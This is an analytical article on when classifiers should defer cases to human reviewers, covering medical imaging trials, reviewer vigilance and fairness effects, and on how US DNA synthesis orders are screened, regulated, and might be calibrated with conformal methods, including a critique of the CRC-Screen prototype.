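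All of this requires training examples that each include the input, the true label and a reviewer's answer, even for cases that the machine will later answer itself. If reviewers have seen only deferred cases, their accuracy on the rest is unknown. Madras and colleagues suggest that the answers could come from many people rather than one reviewer, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training when some answers are missing. Reviewers' accuracy on rare classes is still hard to estimate. If a reviewer recognises 19 of 20 hazardous cases, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 75% to almost 100%, which is too wide to tell which of the two reviewers in the table they resemble.

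Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using networks with extra information as simulated reviewers. In one test, they reversed 30% of the reviewer's answers for one subgroup, such as younger defendants. The system sent fewer cases from that subgroup to the reviewer, and at every deferral rate the system and reviewer together were more accurate than with ordinary abstention. Real reviewers' weaknesses are probably harder to learn than a fixed rate of random errors in one subgroup.

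### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

With a fixed threshold, the reviewers' workload depends on the cases that arrive, while a fixed budget keeps the workload the same and moves the threshold. Suppose reviewers can handle 300 cases a day, which is what a threshold of 0.85 sends them in the example. One day the numbers of cases scored at 0.80 and 0.60 each double from 150 to 300. The fixed threshold sends reviewers all 600 cases, and half of them have to wait. Under the fixed budget, reviewers take the 300 cases at 0.60 and the machine answers the 300 at 0.80, getting about 60 wrong. These extra errors may be harder to notice than a delay, so an operator with a budget should also track the scores of the cases that just missed review.

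Limiting the number of reviews has the same effect as raising the penalty for each review, c. With the 95% reviewer and a limit of 150 reviews, the best decisions are those the formula gives when c rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The operator should rank cases by q − p, the expected gain from review, or by the gain per minute if some reviews take longer than others.

Bondi and colleagues chose their classifier's deferral range to maximise accuracy while limiting the share of photographs it deferred. They settled on 1%, which they estimated would take at most 3 hours of human time a month instead of 302. The 302-hour figure seems to be based on ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs. Using their own estimate of one second for easy photographs would reduce it to about 33 hours.

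A better deferral rule can also reduce the number of cases people review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36%, with the same F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms).

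### Deferral in medical imaging

The largest test used breast scans. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe CoDoC, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. It leaves the diagnostic program unchanged and uses only its confidence score:

1. For each case in a tuning set, record the program's score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' conclusion.
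2. Estimate how the scores are distributed for each of the four combinations of diagnosis and conclusion. Smooth the estimates, because there are few cancers and many different thresholds would fit the raw data equally well.
3. At each score, compare the program's expected performance with the clinicians', using a weight that the user chooses for missed disease against false alarms.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinicians do better.

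The British test data covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each scan, with a third opinion if necessary. The last two rows show CoDoC deferring to this full process at two settings.

| System | Cancers missed | False alarms among women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 35.1% | 6.1% |
| Two readers | 32.4% | 3.9% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 31.7% | 3.1% |
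| CoDoC, set for fewer misses | 29.0% | 4.9% |

At the first setting, CoDoC saved 1.4 human readings per case, about two-thirds of the work. The abstract reports 25% fewer false alarms than with two readers, but the figures in the table give about 20% fewer.

On one American dataset, the program was worse than a single clinician on both measures, but combining them cut false alarms from 15.5% to 9.1% without increasing missed cancers. That test set seems to have contained only about 30 cancers, so the miss rate is very uncertain. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have helped significantly.

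These tests reused decisions that clinicians had already made during ordinary work. The clinicians were reading the easy scans as well as the doubtful ones, and nobody had told them that a program was passing them its doubtful cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical.

### How people respond to a deferral

Bondi and colleagues tested whether what people are told about a deferred case affects their accuracy. They showed 198 people 80 deferred wildlife photographs each, and varied whether the screen said the classifier had deferred and whether it showed the classifier's prediction. People were right 61.9% of the time when they were told only that the classifier had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they were told neither. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult, but they didn't measure time or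 effort.

Showing people the classifier's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Without a deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the classifier when it was right, so a correct prediction had fewer wrong answers to correct.

The harm depends on how often the classifier is wrong. By design, it was wrong on half of the photographs in this study, but it was wrong on 42% of all the photographs it deferred. At that error rate, the same two effects would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit of deferral would also be small. People in the two conditions without a prediction were right on 66% of the photographs that the classifier got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Across all deferred photographs, that would make them right about 60%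 of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier. Experienced reviewers may do better, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact results to carry over to other tasks.

### Prediction sets as advice

A reviewer could receive a prediction set instead of a single prediction. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), Eleni Straitouri and colleagues proposed requiring the expert to choose from the set. A smaller set makes the choice easier but leaves out the true label more often, so they searched for the coverage level that gave the highest accuracy. They tested this on simulated experts.

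*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. They identified objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or kinds of names in sentences. They received no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels on all three tasks, with 59.1% accuracy compared with 55.4% for emotions. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

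This is good evidence that people can use the sets, but weaker evidence for deferral. On two of the three tasks, the model's top label was right more often than people were, even when they had the model's help. On the emotion task, the model alone was right 67% of the time. The sets also helped most when they contained one label, and an abstaining classifier would usually answer those cases itself.

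*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a reviewer to use a prediction set with several labels is underdefined. The set {cat, fox}, for example, could come from scores of 0.66 and 0.30 or of 0.49 and 0.48, and it doesn't show which label is more likely. A calibrated probability would let the reviewer weigh the consequences of each error.

Language models can give more detailed advice. In a test with 200 medical cases, *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* found that a model trained to explain its uncertainty made experts 10.7% better at recognising when a diagnosis was uncertain, but did not substantially improve their diagnoses.

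### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets where networks rely on misleading cues. In one dataset, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs often show a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. A network that relies on the tube will miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

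Abstention raised average accuracy on every dataset but helped the worst group least. On a language task, cutting the answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, a stricter threshold lowered the worst group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that this happens when a group's accuracy starts below 50% and its scores follow a common symmetric pattern, because its most confident predictions are then the most likely to be wrong.

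As a remedy, they propose training the network to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group, but the method needs group labels for the training data.

Another reply is that these figures leave out the deferred cases. Suppose a network classifies 40 of a group's 100 cases correctly. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it answers only 40 cases and gets 10 right, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is 25%, down from 40% on all cases. If a reviewer gets 57 of the other 60 right, accuracy for the whole group rises to 67%. Deferral may thus help the group even when it lowers the network's accuracy on the cases it answers. But the reviewer never sees the network's 30 confident errors, and most of the gain disappears if the reviewer is also bad at this group's cases.

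### Reviewers who rarely see a hazard

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who sees almost only false alarms may become less careful in the same way, so a reviewer's accuracy can depend on the threshold for sending cases to review.

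Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are hazardous. A strict screen flags 95 of the hazards and 2% of the harmless cases, so about one flag in 22 is a real hazard. A looser screen flags 99 hazards and 10% of the harmless cases, so about one flag in 100 is a real hazard. If reviewers miss 10% of the hazards flagged by the strict screen and 30% of those flagged by the looser one, they catch about 86 with the strict screen and 69 with the looser one. If the miss rate with the strict screen stays at 10%, reviewers catch fewer hazards with the looser screen once they miss more than about 14% of the hazards it flags.

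Even the looser screen makes hazards less rare for the reviewer, raising their share from one in 1,000 to one in 100. This is the usual reply, but the participants in Wolfe's experiment still missed many tools at that rate. The trials by Bondi and Cresswell and their colleagues don't settle the matter, because neither tested a rare class.

Operators can also add known hazards to the queue without telling the reviewers which they are, as airport security does with images of weapons. Adding 100 test cases to the strict screen's queue would raise the share of hazards from 4.5% to 9%. The results would also show how often reviewers miss a hazard, which the cost formula and learning to defer both require. The test cases take up review time, and if they are easier to recognise than real hazards, the measured miss rate will be too low.

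## How DNA synthesis orders are flagged and reviewed

DNA synthesis companies have had people review doubtful orders for well over a decade. A customer submits a sequence as a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. Software compares the string with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the order goes ahead; otherwise, a person reviews the match and the customer before the company makes any DNA.

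### From order to shipment

Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, outlines the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. With some detail added from US guidance, it runs as follows:

1. Software compares each stretch of the order, and the protein that stretch would encode, with a database. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so the program looks for the best match.
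2. The software flags the order if the best match belongs to an agent on a government list. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, these are the US list of select agents and toxins and, for international orders, the Commerce Control List of goods under export control.
3. Staff decide whether the match really is a "sequence of concern".
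4. If it is, they check who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and what the DNA is for.
5. The company ships the order, holds it while it asks for more information, or refuses it. It reports orders that look illegitimate to the authorities.

The fourth step can take the most judgement. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists acceptable evidence in its *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023). Some documents, such as an institution's formal approval of the project, can be enough by themselves, while others, such as a publication history and a research plan, count together.

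The guide illustrates this with seven invented cases. In one, a university researcher orders pieces of the gene for an Ebola surface protein. The match is real, so the provider asks for evidence of a legitimate research programme and holds the order until the evidence arrives. In another, a drug company outside the United States orders sequences from a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli*, and the provider checks a list of restricted parties and obtains an export licence before shipping. In a third, an amateur biologist with no institution orders DNA for a data-storage experiment, unaware that some of her order matches part of a plant virus. The provider offers to ship the rest, then fills the whole order once she documents her research.

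None of the seven cases ends in a refusal, which is probably realistic because most people who order a piece of a dangerous virus are studying it. "False flag" can therefore mean either that the software matched a harmless sequence or that it correctly matched a dangerous one ordered by a legitimate virologist. A company that counts only mistaken matches will report a much lower false-flag rate than one that counts every flagged order it shipped.

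### Voluntary screening, 2002 to 2023

Concern about synthetic DNA grew after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 several large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

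In November 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*. The final version came out in 2010 as voluntary best practice. The industry added the guidance to its standards, which were updated in 2017.

In October 2023, HHS replaced the 2010 guidance with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. The new guidance was still voluntary, but it covered DNA companies, their customers, and the makers of benchtop synthesisers (machines that produce DNA inside a laboratory). It also recommended two changes that affect how many orders get flagged. It asked providers to move from screening stretches of 200 nucleotides to stretches of 50 within three years. It also asked them to look, as soon as practical, for any sequence that contributes to disease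 or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a listed organism.

Both changes should catch more hazards, but they will probably also produce more false flags. Dangerous and harmless organisms share short stretches of DNA more often than long ones, and judging what a sequence does is much harder than checking it against a list of regulated agents.

### The federal rules of 2024 and 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024) first made screening a condition of federal funding. Funding agencies had 180 days from its release to require researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that screened. A provider qualified by stating that it followed the framework.

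On 5 May 2025, an executive order from the new administration directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement was 15 months late, which left the framework's next stage in doubt. That stage was due to begin on 13 October 2026, when providers would start screening stretches of 50 nucleotides and trying to detect harmful sequences from unlisted organisms.

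Lawyers and policy researchers disagreed about whether that date still applied. Epstein and colleagues treat the 2025 order as having cancelled the requirements. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote eleven days before the deadline as though the change was going ahead, and noted that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The official wording, that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework, doesn't settle the matter. The question stopped mattering 23 days after the deadline, on 5 November 2026, when the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6).

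NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarise the new policy. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and CITI trains research staff. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, when they buy | The same |
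| What suppliers screen | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Proof of screening | The supplier's own statement | Software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a public list of approved suppliers |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
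| Records | At least three years, under the 2023 guidance | At least eight years |

The reporting rule could increase the burden of false flags. Until now, a false flag has taken some of the provider's staff time and delayed the customer's order. If every flag goes to an authority such as the FBI, investigators will have to sort through the false ones as well.

A violation of the policy can end a researcher's federal funding immediately and bar them from receiving more for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution. The purchasing rules had not taken effect by the end of November 2026. They come into force in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The 2023 guidance remains in place until then, and the policy will replace only the relevant parts of it.

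Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. His comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding.

### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

The 2026 policy doesn't cover privately funded customers, and a later administration could change it. A law could fix both problems. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity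 tools. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197.

Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. The industry's larger companies are in favour, partly because companies that screen orders have to compete with those that don't. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials made the same demand in a June open letter, described in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). California is considering a state law.

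Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares US efforts with those in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that US rules could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because foreign providers that want American customers would have to comply. The size of this effect is uncertain. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and many of them may have few customers with American grants.

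### What providers don't publish

To choose a flagging threshold, a provider needs to know how many orders arrive, what share the software flags, how many flags are false and what a review costs. Providers don't routinely publish any of these figures. Gammack writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. Public statements from the industry are seldom more precise.

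The 2023 companion guide recommends that providers keep records of every match, including those they judged acceptable, along with any follow-up and the reasons for the final decision. A provider that follows this advice has a labelled set of flagged orders. The 2026 policy will require approved suppliers to keep such records, but none of the rules described here requires a provider to publish even a yearly total.

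Some of this information is withheld deliberately. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening. One goal is that public disclosures should not help a bad actor identify weak providers. That is a good reason to keep each company's miss rate private, but a weaker one for withholding industry-wide figures on flag rates, review times and costs, which would not identify individual providers.

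Review time is especially hard to estimate because much of it is spent waiting for the customer. A flagged order stays on hold until the customer sends enough evidence. Some of the work also falls to people outside the company. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the 2026 policy to add a great deal to the workload of institutions' biosafety officers.

### AI-assisted customer verification

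In 2026 Acelas and colleagues compared AI-assisted customer verification, one part of order screening, with verification by human screeners. The AI-assisted process passed about 90% of the study's checks and cost $1.18 per customer. The human screeners passed about 80% and cost $14.04 per customer.

These prices can be applied to the two invented screens in the discussion of reviewers, which each handled 100,000 cases. The strict screen flagged 2,093 and the looser one flagged 10,089. If every flag led to one customer check, the bills would be:

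| | Human screeners | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | $31,400 | $2,100 |
| Looser screen | $151,300 | $10,100 |

At these prices, the looser screen with AI assistance would cost about a third as much as the strict screen with human screeners, so a provider could afford to flag more orders. However, the figures leave out the expert's assessment of the sequence, which may require a scarcer skill.

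A provider would also need to know how often each process approves an illegitimate customer, which is the error that matters most. Average accuracy doesn't show this rate because such customers are so rare. A cautious provider could use the AI system to gather and summarise the evidence, and leave the decision on any confirmed sequence of concern to a person.

### Updating the screening software

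Customer checks can help only if the software flags the order first. Most screening tools look for resemblance to known sequences, but AI programs can now design proteins that differ from any found in nature. In computer tests that Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025, the tools failed to flag some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern.

The makers of the tools then improved detection, writing and shipping the fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests revealed a gap in detection, but the researchers did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

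This is an example of distribution shift. The tools had worked on sequences that resembled those in their databases, and new design methods changed what they might receive. The tools will need more updates as those methods improve, and an old test result is weak evidence of how a tool will perform on newer designs. Each update can also change how many harmless orders the tool flags, so a provider would need to recheck its threshold.

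Under the 2026 policy, NIST will test screening software and suppliers by acting as an attacker. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests of this kind by 2030, but this target does not specify how many hazardous sequences a provider may miss and still pass.

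## Applying the three methods to DNA orders

A provider can set a limit on how many hazardous orders it may miss, but then needs a rule that turns a screening tool's scores into decisions. Conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each class suits this task best because it limits errors on hazardous orders, however rare they are. Calibration and selective risk are averages over all orders, almost all of which are harmless.

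### Ship, hold or review

The labels "harmless" and "hazardous" allow four prediction sets. If the set contains only "harmless", the provider ships the order. If it contains only "hazardous", the provider holds the order until staff have checked the customer. If it contains both labels or neither, an expert reviews the sequence.

Suppose a tool measures how far each order is from the nearest known hazard and from the nearest known harmless sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider has 99 hazardous and 999 harmless calibration orders, none of them in the tool's reference collection. The provider accepts a 5% chance of wrongly dropping the label "hazardous" and a 1% chance of wrongly dropping "harmless". *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) allows a different error limit for each class.

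The threshold for "hazardous" is the 95th smallest of the 99 hazard distances, and the threshold for "harmless" is the 990th smallest of the 999 harmless distances. Suppose these thresholds are 0.60 and 0.40. An order keeps a label if its distance for that label is at most that label's threshold.

| Order | Distance from hazards | Distance from harmless sequences | Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
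| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | {harmless} | ship |
| B | 0.15 | 0.75 | {hazardous} | hold |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | {harmless, hazardous} | review |
| D | 0.80 | 0.70 | { } | review |

Order C could be a gene that a pathogen shares with harmless relatives, and order D could encode a newly designed protein that resembles nothing in the collection. Users of image classifiers can replace an empty set with the top label, but a DNA provider shouldn't, because that would discard the warning about order D.

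A hazardous order ships only if its set is {harmless}. On average this happens to at most 5% of hazardous orders, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration hazards. Likewise, the provider wrongly holds at most 1% of harmless orders. Neither guarantee limits the number of reviews. If both distances were random noise, the guarantees would still hold, but about 94% of orders would get both labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that sets like these may disappoint users when there are only two classes, and suggest that calibrated probabilities could be more useful.

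Many tools produce a single hazard score instead of two distances. Such a tool can return either both labels or no labels for middling scores, depending on which threshold is higher, but it can't produce both kinds of set. An empty set then shows only that the score was middling, not that the order is unfamiliar.

### Ten hazards in 100,000 orders

As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 100,000 orders are hazardous and the tool flags all ten.

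| False-flag rate | False flags | Share of flags that are hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

A limit on selective risk is no help here, because shipping every order without looking gives an error rate of only 0.01%.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free tool that compares short stretches of each order with a database of hazards and their predicted variants. In a test on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made, the tool raised an alert for 0.91% of the sequences and denied another 0.41%. Together, that would be about 1,300 in 100,000.

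But Baum and colleagues found no accidental matches among the denied genes, each of which was closely related to the hazard it matched. A better sequence classifier therefore wouldn't remove most of these flags, even though nearly all the customers were presumably legitimate. Only a check on the customer could resolve them. The developers were testing their own tool, and the test measured false alarms, not misses.

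The share of orders that count as hazards therefore depends on how a hazard is defined. Sequences that need a customer check may make up several orders in a thousand, and a provider can collect labelled examples of them to calibrate on. If a hazard instead means an order from someone who intends harm, there may be no examples to calibrate on.

### A probability of 0.90 that becomes 0.18%

Developers usually train and calibrate a classifier on a collection with far more hazards than real orders contain. Suppose a third of the collection is hazardous, and the classifier gives an order a calibrated 0.90 probability of being hazardous. In use, only one order in 10,000 is hazardous. The correction for new class frequencies, which Podkopaev and Ramdas take from Bayes' rule, gives:

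hazardous: 0.90 × 0.0001 / 0.3333 = 0.00027

harmless: 0.10 × 0.9999 / 0.6667 = 0.15

corrected probability of a hazard = 0.00027 / (0.00027 + 0.15) = 0.0018, or 0.18%

This assumes that hazardous and harmless orders each look the same as they did in the collection. Here are the corrected values for some higher scores.

| Probability in the collection | Probability at one hazard in 10,000 |
|---|---|
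| 0.90 | 0.18% |
| 0.99 | 1.9% |
| 0.999 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 67% |

Most of the useful range of scores now lies between 0.99 and 1, where calibration is hardest to check. To check whether a score should be 0.999 or 0.9999, a developer has to distinguish one error in 1,000 from one in 10,000, which takes thousands of examples with scores that high.

An order with a 0.18% chance of being hazardous may still be worth reviewing. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as having to review an order, and reviewers never err, a provider following Chow's rule sends every order with more than a 0.1% chance of being hazardous to a person. To apply this rule, the provider must estimate very small probabilities accurately and know how common hazards are.

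Podkopaev and Ramdas estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled data. One way is to compare the classifier's known error rates with how often it picks each class. This can work when the classes are reasonably common, but not for hazards this rare. A tool that flags 95% of hazards and 1% of harmless orders would flag 1.0094% of all orders if one in 10,000 were hazardous, and 1% if none were. If the provider had measured the false-flag rate on 10,000 harmless orders, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the difference between those two percentages.

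A guarantee on the miss rate doesn't require this estimate, because the miss rate doesn't change when only the share of hazardous orders changes.

### CRC-Screen

Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, built a prototype around such a guarantee. The single-author workshop paper, from May 2026, uses Conformal Risk Control to limit the expected miss rate. Its data come from UniProt, a public database of proteins whose curators attach keywords to each entry. Hasan sampled 200 proteins with the keyword "Toxin" as hazards and 400 without it as harmless examples. Each protein gets three scores:

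- **Sequence similarity** is the largest overlap between the protein's five-amino-acid stretches and those of any toxin in the training data.
- **The language-model score** comes from five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each reads the protein's database entry twice and gives a hazard probability from 0 to 1. The method drops the highest and lowest of the five models' scores and averages the rest.
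- **Text similarity** compares a numerical summary of the database entry with the centres of up to eight clusters of known toxins.

A logistic regression with no negative weights combines the scores, so raising one score can never lower the total. The threshold depends only on the calibration toxins, and each test had about 55 of them. With 55 toxins and a 5% limit, the rule (misses + 1)/56 ≤ 0.05 allows at most one to fall below the threshold.

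Hasan imitated a new kind of hazard by holding out one group of animals at a time, such as scorpions, cone snails or tarantulas. Across ten groups, the screen missed none of 138 toxins and flagged one of 276 harmless proteins. With sequence similarity alone, it flagged every harmless protein. The language models alone also missed no toxins, with an average false-flag rate of 1.75%. The best combination left out sequence similarity and made no errors.

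### Text that real orders don't carry

These results depend on the database text, which gives each protein's name, organism, keywords and function. Hasan writes that an order arrives with such an annotation, but elsewhere describes an order as a sequence with information about the customer. SecureDNA's software reads only a sequence file. A provider could get the text by matching the sequence to a database entry, but this would rely on similarity search, which the paper finds inadequate for unfamiliar toxins. The provider could instead ask the customer for a description, but it might be false.

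The text given to the models may also contain the answer. The keyword "Toxin" defines a hazard in this study, and the published prompt includes each protein's keywords. Under the prompt's scoring guide, anything explicitly annotated as a toxin scores 0.5 or higher. The paper doesn't mention removing the word. If the word stayed in, a program that searched the keywords for "Toxin" would have classified all 138 toxins and all 276 harmless proteins correctly, beating the three-score screen.

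Even without that keyword, the names and descriptions come from curators who already knew what the proteins do. A fairer test would delete the keyword and mask revealing names, and a test on sequences alone would be even closer to a provider's situation.

The held-out groups were also more familiar than they sound. The language models' training data almost certainly included text about snake venom. Pit vipers and true vipers belong to one biological family, and cobras and sea snakes belong to another, so holding out any one of these four groups left a close relative in the data. The four groups account for 59 of the 138 toxins. All ten groups are venomous animals, so the test shows little about unfamiliar viruses or bacteria.

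Hasan points out another leak. The prompt names several high-concern toxins, such as ricin, as examples. This leak probably matters less because none of those examples comes from the ten held-out groups.

### A weak stand-in for deployed tools

In the paper, similarity screening flags 100% of harmless proteins when the hazard comes from an unfamiliar family. But the method there counts exact five-letter matches against only 120 to 137 toxins. Deployed tools use much larger databases, and many can match sequences that differ by substitutions or gaps. SecureDNA flagged or denied about 1.3% of real sequences.

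Hasan acknowledges that the paper does not compare its method with a deployed system, but calls the simple similarity measure a conservative baseline. A weak baseline is not conservative, because it makes the new method look better.

The calibration toxins are a likelier cause of the 100% false-flag rate than the unfamiliar family. The threshold comes from these toxins, which belong to the groups that stayed in the data. The false-flag rate depends on that threshold and on the harmless proteins, so the held-out toxins don't directly affect it. At least two calibration toxins may have shared no five-letter stretch with the training toxins. A rule that allows only one miss would then have to flag every protein, including those with no overlap.

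The harmless examples were probably too easy as well. Hasan drew them at random from the database after excluding proteins with the keyword "Virulence". The sequences SecureDNA flagged were mostly relatives of dangerous agents or parts of them, and these are much harder to classify than ordinary metabolic enzymes.

### What the certificate covers

According to both the paper's abstract and the abstract in the conference listing for Hasan, the screen certifies an expected miss rate of at most α (5% in the main test). This guarantee requires new hazards to be exchangeable with the calibration hazards, and holding out a whole group intentionally breaks that condition.

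The body of the paper does allow for the shift, by adding the total variation distance between the calibration and test scores. This raises the stated ceiling from 5% to between 24% (pit vipers) and 49% (wolf spiders). But Hasan estimates the distance from a 50-bin histogram and concedes that the result is an approximation, not an upper bound. The wolf-spider test had only 15 proteins, so chance alone could produce a large distance. The bins could also hide real differences, so the true ceiling might be higher or lower.

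The perfect test results are also weaker evidence than they look. With no misses among five wolf-spider toxins, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. For the 29 pit-viper toxins, the upper limit is about 10%. Treating all 138 toxins as independent would lower it to 2%, but toxins from the same group often resemble each other. If we count groups instead, having no misses in ten groups is still compatible with misses in up to 26% of new groups.

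Even without shift, the 5% limit holds only on average over calibration sets. With 55 calibration toxins and one miss allowed, about 23% of calibration sets would produce a screen with a true miss rate above 5%. To have 95% confidence in the limit, a provider would need at least 59 calibration hazards and no misses. Hasan's tests had between 51 and 58, so none could provide that confidence at any useful threshold.

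The lowest miss rate that Conformal Risk Control can certify also depends on the number of calibration toxins. With an average of 55.5, it is 1/56.5, or 1.77%. Hasan concludes that the main obstacle is "calibration data, not algorithms", because a 0.1% limit needs 999 calibration hazards and the full database, with about 6,000 reviewed toxins, could supply roughly 1,800 per test.

The paper's own figures suggest otherwise, since the estimated shift was between 19 and 44 percentage points, at least ten times the floor. Collecting more toxins from familiar families wouldn't necessarily reduce the shift. A 0.1% limit would also allow no misses among 1,800 calibration toxins, so a single mislabelled protein could set the threshold and greatly increase false flags.

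The false-flag rate is uncertain too. One flag in 276 would mean about 360 false flags in 100,000 harmless orders, but the 95% upper limit is about 1,700. Both figures apply only if real orders are as easy to classify as the test proteins.

### Searching with sequences alone

A screen can use conformal methods without database text about the order. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues, 2025) applies them to protein search, in which a program looks for known proteins with the same function as a new one. Protein-Vec, the paper's main search model, gives nearly every pair of proteins a similarity between 0.9995 and 1, so its raw scores are hard to interpret. The researchers converted these scores into calibrated probabilities with Venn–Abers predictors and used risk-control methods to choose thresholds.

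The results depended heavily on which type of error was limited. With missed matches limited to 10%, the search still excluded 99% of the database on average, but when the 10% limit applied to false discoveries (wrong matches as a share of those returned), it found only about 25% of the true matches.

*Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives* also limits false discoveries, because every wrong prediction can waste a laboratory experiment. This limit suits a biologist choosing what to test, but not a DNA screen. With ten hazards in 100,000 orders, a 10% limit on false discoveries would allow only about one false flag for every nine hazards found. To meet that limit, the tool would have to flag only the most obvious hazards.

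Boger and colleagues also showed why an empty result can be useful. They tested a program that predicts enzyme functions on an antibody fragment, which is not an enzyme. The program's two usual selection methods each returned an enzyme label, while the conformal method correctly returned none. A screen could likewise send orders that fit no known class to review.

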